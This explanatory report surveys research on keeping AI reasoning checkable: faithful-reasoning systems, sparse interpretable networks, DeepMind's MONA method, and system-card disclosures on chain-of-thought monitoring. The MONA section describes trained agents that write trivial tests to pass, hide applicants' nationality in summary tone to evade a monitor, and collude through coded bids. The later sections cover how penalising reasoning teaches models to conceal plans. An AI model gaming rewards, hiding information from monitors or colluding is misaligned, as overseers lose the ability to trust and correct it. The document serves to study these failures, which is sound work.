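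After each round, a model called the halter decides whether the latest conclusion is enough to answer the question. If it is, the halter compares that conclusion with the answer choices, this time without the question in its input, and picks the closest match. If the system reaches its round limit first, it returns "Unknown". A fourth model scores unfinished chains of reasoning so the system can search through several and keep the best.

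Creswell and Shanahan took their standard of faithfulness from logic. Each step must use only the given facts or earlier conclusions, and each conclusion must follow from what the step uses. The design enforces the first condition but only encourages the second, because a language model draws the conclusions and can still draw one that doesn't follow.

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) uses a different standard, which counts an explanation as faithful if it identifies every factor that mattered and correctly describes how those factors produced the answer. An accurate account of bad reasoning would pass. By this standard, the DeepMind system is only partly faithful, because the chain shows which facts the selection model picked but not why it picked them.

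DeepMind trained each component separately on correct proofs. It never trained the whole system to get the final answer right, as outcome-based reinforcement learning would. It tested the system on ProofWriter, a set of true-or-false logic problems, and on grade-school science questions adapted from the EntailmentBank dataset. Every component and every rival system used a language model with 7 billion parameters.

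| System | Logic problems | Science, relevant facts only | Science, irrelevant facts added |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model writes the proof and the answer | 65.4% | 64.6% | 7.8% |
| Unrestricted proof, then halter | 79.9% | 78.5% | 60.3% |
| Selection and inference, then halter | 78.3% | 72.4% | 55.9% |
| Unrestricted proof, then halter, with search | 85.4% | 82.9% | 76.2% |
| Selection and inference, then halter, with search | 88.1% | 83.2% | 72.9% |

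On the logic problems, the full system scored 23 points higher than a model that wrote the proof and the answer together. But that comparison mixes the effect of the restriction with those of the halter and the search. The restriction's effect on performance is clearer from a comparison with a model that writes its proof freely and then uses the same halter. Without search, restricting the reasoning lowered scores by 1.6, 6.1 and 4.4 points on the three tests. With search, it raised scores by 2.7 and 0.3 points on the first two tests and lowered them by 3.3 on the third.

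Search helped most on long problems. On logic problems that need five steps, the restricted system scored 38.4% without search and 63.4% with it, while the unrestricted one went from 44.6% to 56.8%. A wrong choice early in a chain can ruin every later step, so it helps to be able to abandon a bad chain. The restricted system therefore recovered its lost accuracy by using more computation, much as Leike assumes in his measure of the tax.

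The 3.3-point loss on the third test also came with better proofs. With search, the unrestricted model made up facts in 40% of those problems, while the restricted system did so in almost none. An overseer reading the unrestricted model's proofs would often have seen made-up facts leading to the right answer.

Creswell and Shanahan also replaced the facts for each science question with facts from another question. The model that wrote its proof and answer together still got 30.0% right, nearly half its normal score. Much of its accuracy may therefore have come from memory or luck. The restricted system, without search, fell to 9.4%.

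The main obstacle to wider use is that somebody has to supply the facts, and people rarely give an assistant every fact it needs. Creswell and Shanahan hoped that later work would add a way to look facts up. DeepMind does not appear to have published a direct successor to the system.

### Handing the steps to a solver

A language model can draw wrong conclusions from correct facts. *Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lyu, Havaldar and colleagues, 2023) avoided this by using ordinary software to draw the conclusions. A language model translates the question into subquestions and a program that answers them, and a solver, such as a Python interpreter, runs the program to get the answer.

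The age problem from OpenAI's checkability work, about Aliya, Shawna and Shawna's father, shows what this guarantees. A model might translate it as:

aliya = 3

shawna = 3 × aliya

father = 5 × shawna

The solver returns 45. Python does the arithmetic, so the sneaky prover's first mistake, a wrong multiplication, could not happen here. But its later mistake still could. A program with 5 instead of 3 in the second line would run without an error and return 75. So the solver guarantees that the written steps produce the answer, but not that they describe the right problem.

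*Logic-LM* (2023) applies the same approach to logic puzzles and therefore promises faithful reasoning only if the translation is correct. The program also doesn't show why the model translated the question as it did. A model could write a program designed to give a particular answer, although an overseer could at least find the trick in the program.

This method did not generally reduce accuracy when it appeared. Lyu and colleagues found that it beat ordinary chain-of-thought prompting on nine of ten benchmarks. The biggest improvement, 21.4% in relative terms, was on relational inference, such as working out how two people in a story are related. The language models of the time often made mistakes in calculation and long chains of deduction, which a solver avoids as long as the program is right.

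The losses come from translation. In *FLARE* (2024), Arakelyan, Minervini and colleagues noted that the method needs models specialised in code and struggles with ambiguous tasks. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists further problems with solvers in general: a small translation error can spoil the result, the translation can drop information the answer depends on, and the solver's search can grow exponentially on harder problems.

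*Robustness of Neurosymbolic Reasoners on First-Order Logic Problems* (2025) found a chain of thought more accurate than two solver-based methods, even though solvers ought to do well on formal logic. The most common translation errors were giving a logical relation the wrong number of terms, for example by treating "is taller than" as a property of one person, and writing a symbol the solver could not read. Either error usually stops a solver, though a person would overlook it. The chain of thought sometimes contained invented steps, so its higher accuracy did not make it a better record of the reasoning.

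Some later systems relax the rule that a solver must produce the answer. In *FLARE*, the language model writes a logic program and then simulates running it. Arakelyan and colleagues reported the best results at the time on seven of nine reasoning benchmarks. But a model can depart from the program it is simulating, so they had to measure faithfulness, which a solver would have guaranteed. Two of the five authors worked at Cohere, which develops language models, but that does not show that Cohere used the method in its products.

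*Symbolic-Neural Soft-Logic Reasoning* (2026) keeps the solver but loosens the logical constraints when the translation is faulty or the problem has no unique answer. It can also turn the solver's reasoning into plain text for training other models. A model trained on this text might learn to reason more carefully, but nothing would force its answers to follow from its steps. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) covers many such methods and concludes that they have not completely solved unfaithful reasoning.

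Lyu and colleagues worked at the University of Pennsylvania, so the original method had no AI developer behind it to publish a successor, and other research groups extended it. A similar division of labour has been far more successful in mathematics, where proof checkers now verify what models write.

### Making the network itself easier to follow

All these methods work on text, but a network's internal calculations can be hard to follow even when its text is clear. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) describes an attempt at OpenAI to build models whose internal workings people can trace. The method is not one of the four oversight methods, but it makes the same trade-off, since it restricts how a model computes so that an explanation can match the computation.

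A language model's weights set the strength of the connections between its parts. In an ordinary, or dense, model, nearly all the weights are in use, and each neuron connects to thousands of others. To make a sparse model, OpenAI's researchers kept only the largest weights in each part of the network after each training step and set the rest to zero, gradually lowering the number they kept. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

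They trained these models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close a piece of text with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they removed as much of the network as they could while keeping performance at a set level, and what remained is called a circuit. Circuits in the sparse models were about one-sixteenth the size of those in dense models that predicted text equally well.

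The quotation-mark circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects a quotation mark, and another registers whether it is single or double. An attention head, a component that moves information between positions in the text, then finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end. The behaviour survives when the rest of the network is removed, but not when the circuit is removed. These removal tests give much stronger evidence than the truncation and corruption tests, though for a far simpler behaviour.

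Tracing a circuit also let the researchers predict a failure. To choose between closing a list with one bracket or two, one model averaged a signal from the opening brackets over all the preceding text. They reasoned that a very long list would dilute the average and make the model treat a nested list as a simple one, and it did. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake.

Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing, in training and in use, as dense models of similar ability. In Leike's formula, that is a tax of 9,900% to 99,900%. Leike gives the example of alignment research that would cost 1% of the next model's budget. Even the lower tax would raise that to the whole budget.

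Much of this inefficiency comes from hardware. AI chips are fastest when they multiply solid blocks of numbers, and zeros scattered through a network break up the blocks. Nvidia's H100 can do about 989 trillion operations a second on its specialised circuits for such blocks, and about 60 trillion on the rest of the chip. Gao and colleagues expect better software to help, but argue that sparse models could not match the efficiency of dense models even on chips designed for sparsity.

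In a network with a fixed number of weights, setting more of them to zero made the model less capable but easier to interpret. Larger networks improved both capability and interpretability, but the researchers had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. Interpreting each of three circuits by hand took about a day, and the circuits for harder tasks were only partly understandable.

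Gao and colleagues write that it will be infeasible to train leading models as sparse models or to use the method to interpret leading models fully. They propose building sparse models up to about the ability of GPT-3 to learn which patterns to look for in larger dense models. They also trained sparse models alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that translate between their internal signals. Changing a sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark made the dense model much more likely to use the other type, but a similar experiment on another task had a weaker effect. They suggest using bridges to study a narrow but important behaviour, such as deception, in a model already in use.

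OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), the company's public summary, is slightly more hopeful. It suggests two ways around the inefficiency. One is to extract sparse circuits from existing dense models. The other is to train for interpretability with more efficient techniques, which OpenAI had yet to develop but said "might be easier to put in production".

OpenAI released the sparse models, and other work has built on them. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights can be explained individually, which is not true of dense models. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* was on the programme of the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. OpenAI does not appear to have published a successor that is as capable as GPT-3.

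## Training agents one step at a time on an overseer's approval

Checkability training, decomposition and solvers deal with how a model answers a single question. An agent takes many actions, and its early ones can affect how an overseer judges its later ones. For example, a coding agent that writes its own tests can choose tests that its program will easily pass. Researchers at Google DeepMind designed MONA to stop agents from learning plans like this. MONA rewards each action by how good it looks to an overseer, so it gives up any plan whose value the overseer can't see.

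### From approval-directed agents to MONA

In 2014 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed "approval-directed" agents. Such an agent estimates how highly its overseer would rate each possible action if the overseer thought about it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. At chess it would play the moves its overseer thinks are good, even if better ones exist. Christiano accepted this limit because he expected mistakes to do less harm. If the overseer rated actions carelessly, the agent would act carelessly too, but it probably wouldn't work against the overseer.

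A decade later, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues turned this idea into a training method and tested it in *MONA* (2025). They released the paper in January and published it at that year's International Conference on Machine Learning. The method targets multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward through an undesired plan of two or more steps, none of which would be enough alone.

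In *MONA*, a blog post about the paper, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah name two assumptions behind the choice to target only multi-step hacks. The first is that people can judge a single action more easily than a long series of actions, partly because a series can lead to situations no person has seen before. The second is that single-step hacks usually do less damage than multi-step ones. If either assumption is wrong, preventing only multi-step hacks achieves much less.

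### What changes in the training objective

Let sᵢ be the situation at step i, a the action the agent takes there, and r the reward. E stands for the expected value, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count. The three objectives are:

Ordinary training: choose a to maximise r(sᵢ, a) + E[γ r(sᵢ₊₁, aᵢ₊₁) + γ² r(sᵢ₊₂, aᵢ₊₂) + …]

Myopic training: choose a to maximise r(sᵢ, a)

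MONA: choose a to maximise rᴵ(sᵢ, a) + rᴬ(sᵢ, a)

Ordinary training credits an action with the rewards that follow from it. Myopic training sets the discount factor γ to zero, which removes all later rewards, so on its own it tends to produce an agent that can't work towards distant goals. MONA keeps the immediate reward, rᴵ, and adds an approval reward, rᴬ, which is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the agent's prospects. The agent can still learn long plans, but the foresight in them has to come from the overseer.

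In DeepMind's version, the coding agent writes tests and then a program to pass them. Another model rates the tests for correctness, and that rating counts a tenth as much as the share of tests the program passes. Suppose, with invented scores, that a thorough set of tests and a trivial set both get 0.9 for correctness, and that the program passes 60% of the thorough tests and all of the trivial ones. Ordinary training with γ = 1 gives a total reward of 0.09 + 0.60 = 0.69 for the thorough tests and 0.09 + 1.00 = 1.09 for the trivial ones, so it pushes the agent towards trivial tests. Under MONA, the reward for writing the tests is 0.09 either way, so the agent gains nothing by making them trivial.

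MONA works even if nobody notices that the tests are trivial, because it removes the benefit of setting up a hack, including one nobody has thought of. Ordinary training keeps rewarding a hack until someone spots it and changes the reward.

Farquhar and colleagues state this as a theorem about control incentives. An agent has a control incentive on something if it could get more reward by controlling it directly. When choosing an action, an ordinary agent has an incentive to control every later situation and reward in the task, while a MONA agent has an incentive to control only the current situation and the two rewards for the current action.

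MONA still leaves the agent a reason to mislead the overseer about its current action. For example, a chatbot that flatters its user to get a better rating is hacking its reward in a single step, which MONA does not prevent. In some runs of the coding experiment, the agent wrote a long list of special cases that returned the expected answer to each test. This didn't increase its reward in the end, but only because the researchers had also penalised long programs.

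The theorem is about incentives, so it does not guarantee behaviour. An agent could carry out the first half of a hack by chance, because that half looked good by itself. It could also have learned goals that differ from its reward, and take a step now that commits it to pursuing them later.

### Why it is not enough to reward the steps

Process supervision also rewards individual steps, and researchers at DeepMind and OpenAI had tried it on mathematics problems in 2022 and 2023. Unlike training one step at a time, it may still use standard reinforcement learning, which passes later rewards back to earlier steps. An agent trained that way learns steps that look good and lead to a high final reward, which can include steps that prepare a hack unnoticed.

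In the discussion below the blog post, one of the MONA authors described the choice of whether to reward steps or outcomes as largely separate from the choice of whether to let rewards flow backwards to earlier steps. The paper's main experiments test only the second choice. Both agents received the same rewards for the same steps, so the "ordinary" agent already had a form of process supervision.

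The overseer's approval must reflect how good an action seems before anyone sees its results. Farquhar and colleagues describe several ways to produce this approval, from safest to least safe. In the safest, the overseer asks whether the action would help them if they had to finish the task themselves. This is very restrictive, so the researchers expect that it will often be better to ask how useful the action would be if the agent carried on, without looking at what it does next. In the least safe, the overseer lets the whole task play out and scores each action by the result, which is the same as ordinary training.

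An overseer could use a prediction market, paying traders to forecast how well an action will turn out. The blog post lists this as an acceptable source of approval, but the paper warns that traders might foresee that a hack would succeed and bid up its price without explaining why. The overseer would then reward a plan they did not understand.

### Three environments built to be hacked

The researchers built two environments for Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small Google language model, and one for a much simpler agent on a grid.

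In the first, test-driven development, the model read a short Python problem, wrote ten tests for it, and then wrote a program to pass them. The rater checked whether the tests were valid and correct but ignored how much of the problem they covered. There were 649 problems for training and 500 for evaluation, each with hidden tests that measured whether the program really worked. Gemini was already good at such problems, so the researchers told it that it was a bad programmer who should write incorrect solutions. This left room for training to improve its performance, though they believe it also subtly affected what the model learned.

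Both agents improved for the first 300 to 400 training steps. By about step 500, the ordinary agent had started to cheat. When asked to sort a list, it wrote ten identical tests using the already sorted list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, and a program that returned its input unchanged. The MONA agent called Python's sorting function. Later, the ordinary agent often wrote programs that returned a constant. Over ten runs of each method, the ordinary agent scored higher on its own tests, and the MONA agent did better on the hidden tests. The paper shows these results only as curves, so the size of the gap is hard to state.

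The second environment imitates a lender that wants to ignore nationality. The model summarised a loan application, then accepted or rejected it based on the summary alone. A monitor penalised any mention or hint of nationality. The researchers invented the data so that all Welsh applicants and no English applicants deserved a loan, while cash flow predicted the right decision only 70% of the time. A right decision earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 1, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 points.

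The ordinary agent scored close to 1 while almost never triggering the monitor. It had learned to hide the applicant's nationality in the tone of the summary. One applicant was a 38-year-old teacher who earned $61,468 a year and spent $61,113. When she was Welsh, the agent described her debt-to-income ratio as very low. When the researchers changed only her nationality to English, it wrote that her finances left very little disposable income. Swapping nationalities this way sharply lowered the ordinary agent's score but made no real difference to the MONA agent's, which was about 0.4.

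The monitor did not cause the hiding. In one run the researchers accidentally set it to reward the agent for mentioning nationality instead of penalising it, and the ordinary agent still hid nationality. They think the model tended to avoid the subject before this training began, and that training reinforced the habit. So a model's reasoning may leave out important information even if its developer never penalises it for what it writes.

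A further test on the loan task shows how easily approval can come to depend on outcomes again. The researchers scored each summary by giving it to a frozen copy of the model and checking whether that copy made the right decision. The agent in training no longer had a future self to coordinate with, but it learned to sway the frozen copy through the summary's tone, and its decisions once again depended on nationality.

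In the third environment, Camera Dropbox, an agent on a four-by-four grid earns 1 point for each box it pushes into a hole and loses 0.01 for each move. A camera ends the task when it detects a box entering the hole. The designers want one box in the hole, but an agent that first blocks the camera with a box can push both boxes in. The approval came from a computed solution to the intended task, with varying amounts of random noise added to imitate an imperfect overseer.

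*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) gives final figures from the data DeepMind released. The ordinary agent hacked in 91.5% of cases and behaved as intended in 7.7%. The MONA agent never hacked and behaved as intended in 99.9% of cases.

| Environment | Reward used in training | What the designers wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Test-driven development | Ordinary training scored higher | MONA did better on hidden tests |
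| Loan applications | Ordinary training close to 1, MONA about 0.4 | Only MONA's decisions ignored nationality |
| Camera Dropbox, before the cost of moves | 2 for the hack, 1 for the intended behaviour | 0 for the hack, 1 for the intended behaviour |

Farquhar and colleagues also varied how far ahead the agent looked in the grid. An agent trained over a longer horizon solved the task more often, but also hacked more often. With noisier approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do well, though even with a lot of noise some horizons gave good results without hacking. When blocking the camera took two or three boxes instead of one, the horizon could safely be longer. In practice, a developer would not know how complicated the easiest hack was, and would have to guess at a safe horizon, erring toward a shorter one.

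Another grid experiment supports the incentive explanation over the possibility that MONA worked only because its agents never came across the hack. The researchers started with an agent that hacked every time, and MONA trained it to stop in about as many steps as learning the task from scratch took.

### What MONA costs when there is nothing to hack

On the loan task, MONA was about 30 percentage points less accurate than ordinary training, a larger loss than the roughly 20 points from checkability training on school mathematics. But ordinary training gained all 30 of those points by using nationality, which the designers had ruled out. In the other two environments, too, the reward MONA lost was mostly reward for cheating. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about how much performance MONA would lose on a task where ordinary training would have led to good behavior.

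In theory, MONA can avoid any loss of performance. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the overseer's approval matches the true long-term value of every action, MONA finds the best possible plan. If approval instead reflects how well a particular expert would do from each point onwards, MONA does at least as well as that expert. The size of the loss depends on how much an agent could discover by trial and error that the overseer would not have foreseen.

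Training an agent on an overseer's approval of each step can sacrifice a lot of performance in Go. In 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol, and its 37th move in the second game looked like a blunder to top players, who later recognised it as brilliant. An overseer scoring moves one at a time would probably have marked it down. Go has a perfectly specified reward, so this caution would have gained nothing. On a task with a flawed reward, a strange plan that scores well may be a discovery or a hack, and the overseer may be unable to tell which.

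A reader of the blog post asked for tests on tasks that the researchers had not selected for being hackable, and for work on closing the gap with ordinary training. A co-author replied that the team wanted this too and had tried more realistic settings at the start, but had found it very hard to get any multi-step reinforcement learning to work on language models, with or without MONA. The core team had since moved on to other work and would not return to the question soon. A company deciding whether to adopt MONA therefore lacks the most useful number, which is how much performance it would lose on ordinary agent tasks.

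Other readers doubted that such an agent would be much use. One worried that an agent trained to operate a computer would learn actions that merely looked good to its judges. An author replied with the example of booking a restaurant table. An inattentive overseer might approve a click on "Menu", but would then approve going back and then clicking "Book", so the agent might waste some clicks but would still get the table. The author also suggested letting the overseer see the immediate result of each action. This was a small step towards judging by outcomes, but it seemed safe and would prevent many simple errors.

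Another reader asked why the overseer should not just choose the actions itself. The authors answered that judging an action is often easier than thinking of it, and that MONA agents in both language-model experiments improved at the real task. The coding result is weaker evidence for this because the researchers had told the agent, but not the rater, to be bad at programming.

MONA's advantage also depends on ordinary training finding the hack, which it failed to do in a fourth environment. Two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions. Each had a private limit for every item and, when it won, earned the difference between that limit and the price. Each agent had the higher limit in exactly half of the auctions, so both could profit by taking turns winning items for a penny. The researchers expected ordinary training to find this strategy, and MONA, which treated each auction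 separately, to produce agents that bid up to their limits.

The MONA agents bid up to their limits, and eventually the ordinary agents did too. Before that, some ordinary agents colluded by telling each other their limits openly, while others used the opening bid as a code, with 0.0001 for a high limit and 0.01 for a low one. These methods earned more, but none lasted. Farquhar and colleagues blame the learning set-up, which had to update two agents at once over much longer tasks, and they report the result as inconclusive. The result does show that a multi-step hack can be available and profitable without ordinary training settling on it, and in such a case MONA adds restrictions for no gain.

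### How close chatbot training already was

Companies were already training chatbots in much the same way before the paper appeared. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people typically compare or rate single replies, often considering whether a reply will help the user later. The company then trains the model to write replies that would get high ratings. If one reply counts as one step, this is myopic training on approval. The model isn't rewarded for steering a conversation so that a later reply scores well. The MONA researchers have made this comparison, and they consider training on single replies safer than rewarding the model for the result of a whole conversation or task.

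In that sense, something close to MONA was standard for chatbots until developers began to train agents on the outcomes of long tasks. That change removed a protection that few people had recognized. But counting human-feedback training as adoption of MONA would be misleading, because companies had used it for years before the paper and did not choose it to prevent multi-step hacking.

MONA also allows settings between chatbot-style training and ordinary reinforcement learning. A developer can train each action on rewards from the next few steps and rely on approval for everything later. The grid experiments tested settings of this kind by using different horizons.

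MONA's effect also depends on what counts as a step. A chatbot's reply used to be a few paragraphs, which a person could read and judge. A reasoning model may write thousands of words before it answers, and an agent may run dozens of commands in one turn. If all of that counts as one step, MONA puts no limit on what happens inside it. Farquhar and colleagues advise making steps no larger than an overseer can evaluate accurately, and small enough that no single step could do unacceptable harm. For a very capable agent, that could mean very short steps and many judgements.

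### Replacing the perfect overseer

The best results on the grid relied on approval computed from a perfect solution to the task, which no real overseer would have. In March 2026, Heath, an independent researcher, made a first attempt at training a model to give the approval instead. The grid was the natural place to start because DeepMind had released its code for that environment, while its training procedure for the language models includes proprietary details.

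Heath's learned overseer consists of two simple classifiers. One estimates the probability that an action belongs to the intended behaviour, and the other estimates the probability that it belongs to a hack. The reward is the first probability minus the second. In the best run, the agent never hacked, but it did what the designers wanted only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% under perfect approval.

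The lack of hacking is weak evidence for the method, because an agent that fails at nearly everything has few chances to hack. Heath trained this agent for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, and ran most configurations only once. Longer training might have produced a competent agent or brought the hacking back. Heath acknowledges this and describes the work as a pilot. The figures of 91.5% and 0% are not an independent replication, since they come from DeepMind's released data rather than a full new run.

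Training the overseer's second classifier requires examples that people already recognise as hacking, but MONA is meant to work when nobody can recognise the hacking. A test closer to that purpose would train the overseer only on people's opinions of which actions seem sensible, and then check whether the agent became competent without finding a hack those people had missed.

No developer appears to have reported using MONA to train a large agent. Farquhar and colleagues advised against using it on the systems of early 2025, which they thought were too weak, and too rarely used for high-stakes work, to justify its drawbacks. They recommended better monitoring first, and saw a case for MONA only where a developer could not tolerate even rare hidden failures and did not trust its monitor to catch them. Given that advice, DeepMind was probably not using MONA in production training at the time.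 The advice is not evidence about later models or other companies, so the grade for those is "not disclosed".

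## What developers' documents say about how released models are trained

A model's system card is the most likely place for a developer to disclose that it trained a released model with one of the four methods. In its card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI mentions none of them in its description of the model's training and alignment or in its main findings on monitorability. It does disclose the related practice of avoiding rewarding or penalising a model for what it writes in its chain of thought. OpenAI and Anthropic have both departed from this practice by accident, and checkability training, as Kirchner and colleagues published it, would require departing from it.

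### What the newest system cards disclose

OpenAI published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* on 3 September 2026, alongside what was then its most capable widely available model. In the card's three short paragraphs on data and training, OpenAI says that it filtered the training data, and that reinforcement learning teaches its models to think before they answer, try different strategies and recognise their mistakes. It does not explain how it grades the models' work during reinforcement learning.

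Elsewhere in the card, OpenAI attributes Astra's better alignment to changes ranging from the mix of pretraining data to the grading in reinforcement learning. It taught Astra its Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave, by having it work through a large set of examples. It also trained Astra against an automated attacker so that the model would resist malicious instructions, and trained it to follow a policy on when to ask for a user's approval. Training also penalises cheating and unauthorised actions, but OpenAI gives too little detail to tell how. The penalty could come from a small verifier like the one Kirchner and colleagues used, an overseer judging each step as in MONA, or a program that checks whether the model has tampered with a test.

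The card gives so little detail about training that a method's absence there proves little. The omission counts for more in the discussion of monitorability, where OpenAI reports that Astra's chain of thought reveals substantially less than its predecessor's did. OpenAI says it is trying to reverse part of the change in later training runs and is investigating monitors that read a network's internal signals, as well as ways to train for monitorability without teaching a model to hide things. If it had already been training Astra to make its work easier to check, this would have been an obvious place to say so. The omission therefore makes it less likely that OpenAI used one of the four methods on Astra for oversight. It is much weaker evidence about whether OpenAI reused part of a method to raise performance, which the company had no reason to mention there. Astra's grade is "not disclosed".

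This finding applies to one card. It does not cover Google DeepMind's model cards or OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which followed on 17 November and has its own section on training. It also does not cover Anthropic's cards for Claude Fable 5.1, published on 1 September, and for Claude Fable 5.2, a model released on 9 November with *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026) provides a little indirect evidence about the Fable 5.2 card in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. He reviews each new card for what has changed, and he headed his discussion of the training section "The Usual Model Training Summary". That suggests he found no striking new method in it, but he would not have noticed that a method was missing if Anthropic had left it out of every earlier card too.

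### Keeping the reasoning out of the reward

In the Astra card, OpenAI writes that it is "fairly confident that there are no significant direct CoT grading pressures", where CoT means chain of thought. In other words, it believes that training directly rewarded or penalized Astra little, if at all, for the content of its reasoning.

The case for this practice comes from OpenAI's paper *CoT Monitoring*, released in March 2025. As its researchers scaled up reinforcement learning, their agents' reward hacks became more complex and harder to detect. The only general remedy was for people to watch the agents for unintended behaviour, and the researchers doubted that people could keep up. Models that reason in writing gave monitors more information. But if developers penalise a model whenever a monitor finds a plan to cheat in its reasoning, the model can avoid the penalty either by not cheating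 or by not writing the plan down, and training does not distinguish between the two. OpenAI therefore recommended that developers not train the chain of thought to look good.

The practice can be written as a condition on the reward. Let x be the task, z the chain of thought, and y everything else the model produces, including its actions and its reply. The reward R leaves the reasoning alone if:

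R(x, z, y) = R(x, z′, y) for any two chains of thought z and z′

If the task, the actions and the reply stay the same, changing the reasoning must not change the reward. For example, when a coding model tampers with a test, a program that detects the altered file can penalize it under this rule, because altering the file was one of the model's actions. A penalty from a grader that found the plan in the model's reasoning breaks the rule, even if the developer meant to punish only the tampering.

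The condition removes any reward for how the reasoning looks to a reader. Training can still change the reasoning, because outcome-based reinforcement learning strengthens whatever reasoning led to well-rewarded replies and actions.

The word "significant" in OpenAI's sentence allows for small accidental exposures. "Direct" allows for indirect pressure, such as habits a model learns from rewards on its replies and carries over into its reasoning. "Fairly confident" is a judgement, and OpenAI does not give its grounds alongside the statement. The practice has also not been enough to keep the reasoning informative, since Astra's monitorability fell anyway.

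Other OpenAI documents from late 2026 show how much the company relies on readable reasoning. *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (29 October 2026) describes four automated layers of monitoring followed by a human response, and has a section on monitoring agents without giving them an incentive to obfuscate. In a research post of 10 November, OpenAI calls monitorability a "core pillar" of its safety cases, which are its arguments that a system is safe enough to train or use.

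A developer that leaves the reasoning out of the reward gives up a training signal that is easy to get. OpenAI's monitors cover all of Astra's work with tools, including its training runs, and check the chain of thought along with the actions. The company could penalize what the monitors flag and would probably see fewer flags right away. It also gives up the chance to train the reasoning to be brief, polite or easy to follow, and to reward good intermediate steps, which might raise accuracy on some tasks.

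In return, OpenAI can use the reasoning as evidence. Before releasing Astra, it replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff with both Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. A chain-of-thought monitor flagged seriously misaligned behaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol. Astra's reasoning also showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of the tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. If training had taught Astra not to write down bad intentions or suspicions about tests, both of its figures would be too low and the comparison with Sol would be unreliable.

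OpenAI has also said it will not accept a further loss of monitorability "beyond a limit" unless it finds new ways to show that a model's alignment carries over to new situations. This comes close to a promise to sacrifice performance, because keeping it could mean holding back a more capable model. But the Astra card states the promise without specifying the limit, so outsiders would have trouble telling whether the company had kept it.

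Anthropic's position has been less firm. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risks of misaligned AI, traces that position over time in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*. When Anthropic trained Claude Opus 4, it apparently had not decided whether to avoid training on the chain of thought. By the time of Claude Opus 4.6, it was reporting such training as a technical error, which implies that it meant to avoid it by then. Redwood's researchers add that keeping the chain of thought monitorable was still not a top priority for Anthropic, whose risk reports did not rely much on monitorability.

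### Errors that exposed the reasoning

The largest disclosed error affected Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic did not make generally available but gave to a limited set of partners for defensive cybersecurity work. In a risk update, Anthropic reported that a technical error had exposed the model's chain of thought to the reward function in about 8% of training episodes. The same error had already affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. It occurred only in training on graphical computer use, office tasks and a small set of science and engineering problems, according to a passage quoted by a reader of Redwood's post, apparently from Anthropic's own account.

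Redwood Research called this at least the second independent incident of its kind at Anthropic. An earlier error exposed the reasoning of Opus 4.6 in far fewer episodes, but mostly near the end of training, when the exposure may have influenced the finished model more. Redwood also lists Opus 4, but attributes that case to unclear priorities rather than a technical fault.

OpenAI later disclosed a similar mistake, which a researcher at Redwood Research assessed in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*. During part of the training of several recent models, the language models that graded their work could see their chain of thought. OpenAI found the problem after building a system to detect such exposure automatically and running it over past training.

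| Developer and models | Share of training affected | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Claude Opus 4 | Not stated by Redwood | Unclear priorities about training on reasoning |
| Anthropic: Claude Opus 4.6 | Less than 0.01% of samples, mostly near the end | Technical error |
| Anthropic: Claude Mythos Preview, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 | About 8% of episodes | A separate technical error |
| OpenAI: several models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking | 1.5% of trajectories for GPT-5.4 Thinking | Graders could see the reasoning |

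Redwood's researchers thought the 8% error would have been easy to catch if someone who knew what to look for had read 100 random examples of exactly what the reward function received. If 8% of episodes were affected, the chance of a sample that size containing none of them would be 0.92¹⁰⁰, or about 0.02%. At the smaller error's rate of 0.01%, a sample of 100 would include an affected episode only about 1% of the time, and a 95% chance of including one would take about 30,000 examples.

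An automated test can check far more. The developer replaces only the chain of thought in a finished episode and checks whether the reward changes by more than its usual random variation, which directly tests the condition R(x, z, y) = R(x, z′, y). Redwood estimated that noticing the problem in Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 would have taken a few hours of someone's time, and that a fairly reliable process for catching faulty training environments would have taken a couple of weeks. Its researchers were guessing about how Anthropic works internally, but they suspected that many groups were building training environments in parallel and that nobody was responsible for checking all of them for this problem.

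It is hard to say how much these errors changed the models. According to Redwood, Anthropic acknowledged that accidental training pressure of this kind can make a developer's evaluations badly misleading. Because Anthropic's risk report did not rely much on the chain of thought, the error did less damage to its safety argument than a similar one would do to OpenAI's. Redwood's researchers said the incident made them significantly less confident that Mythos Preview's reasoning would show any intent to misbehave. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, guessed that Anthropic's models reveal less of their reasoning than OpenAI's do, but he did not think these accidents were the main reason.

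OpenAI investigated its error and concluded that a substantial effect was unlikely. It found no easily measurable difference between the rewards graders gave with and without access to the reasoning, and its measure of monitorability stayed fairly constant during the affected stages of training. Redwood's reviewer mostly agreed, and wrote that this evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the error had raised.

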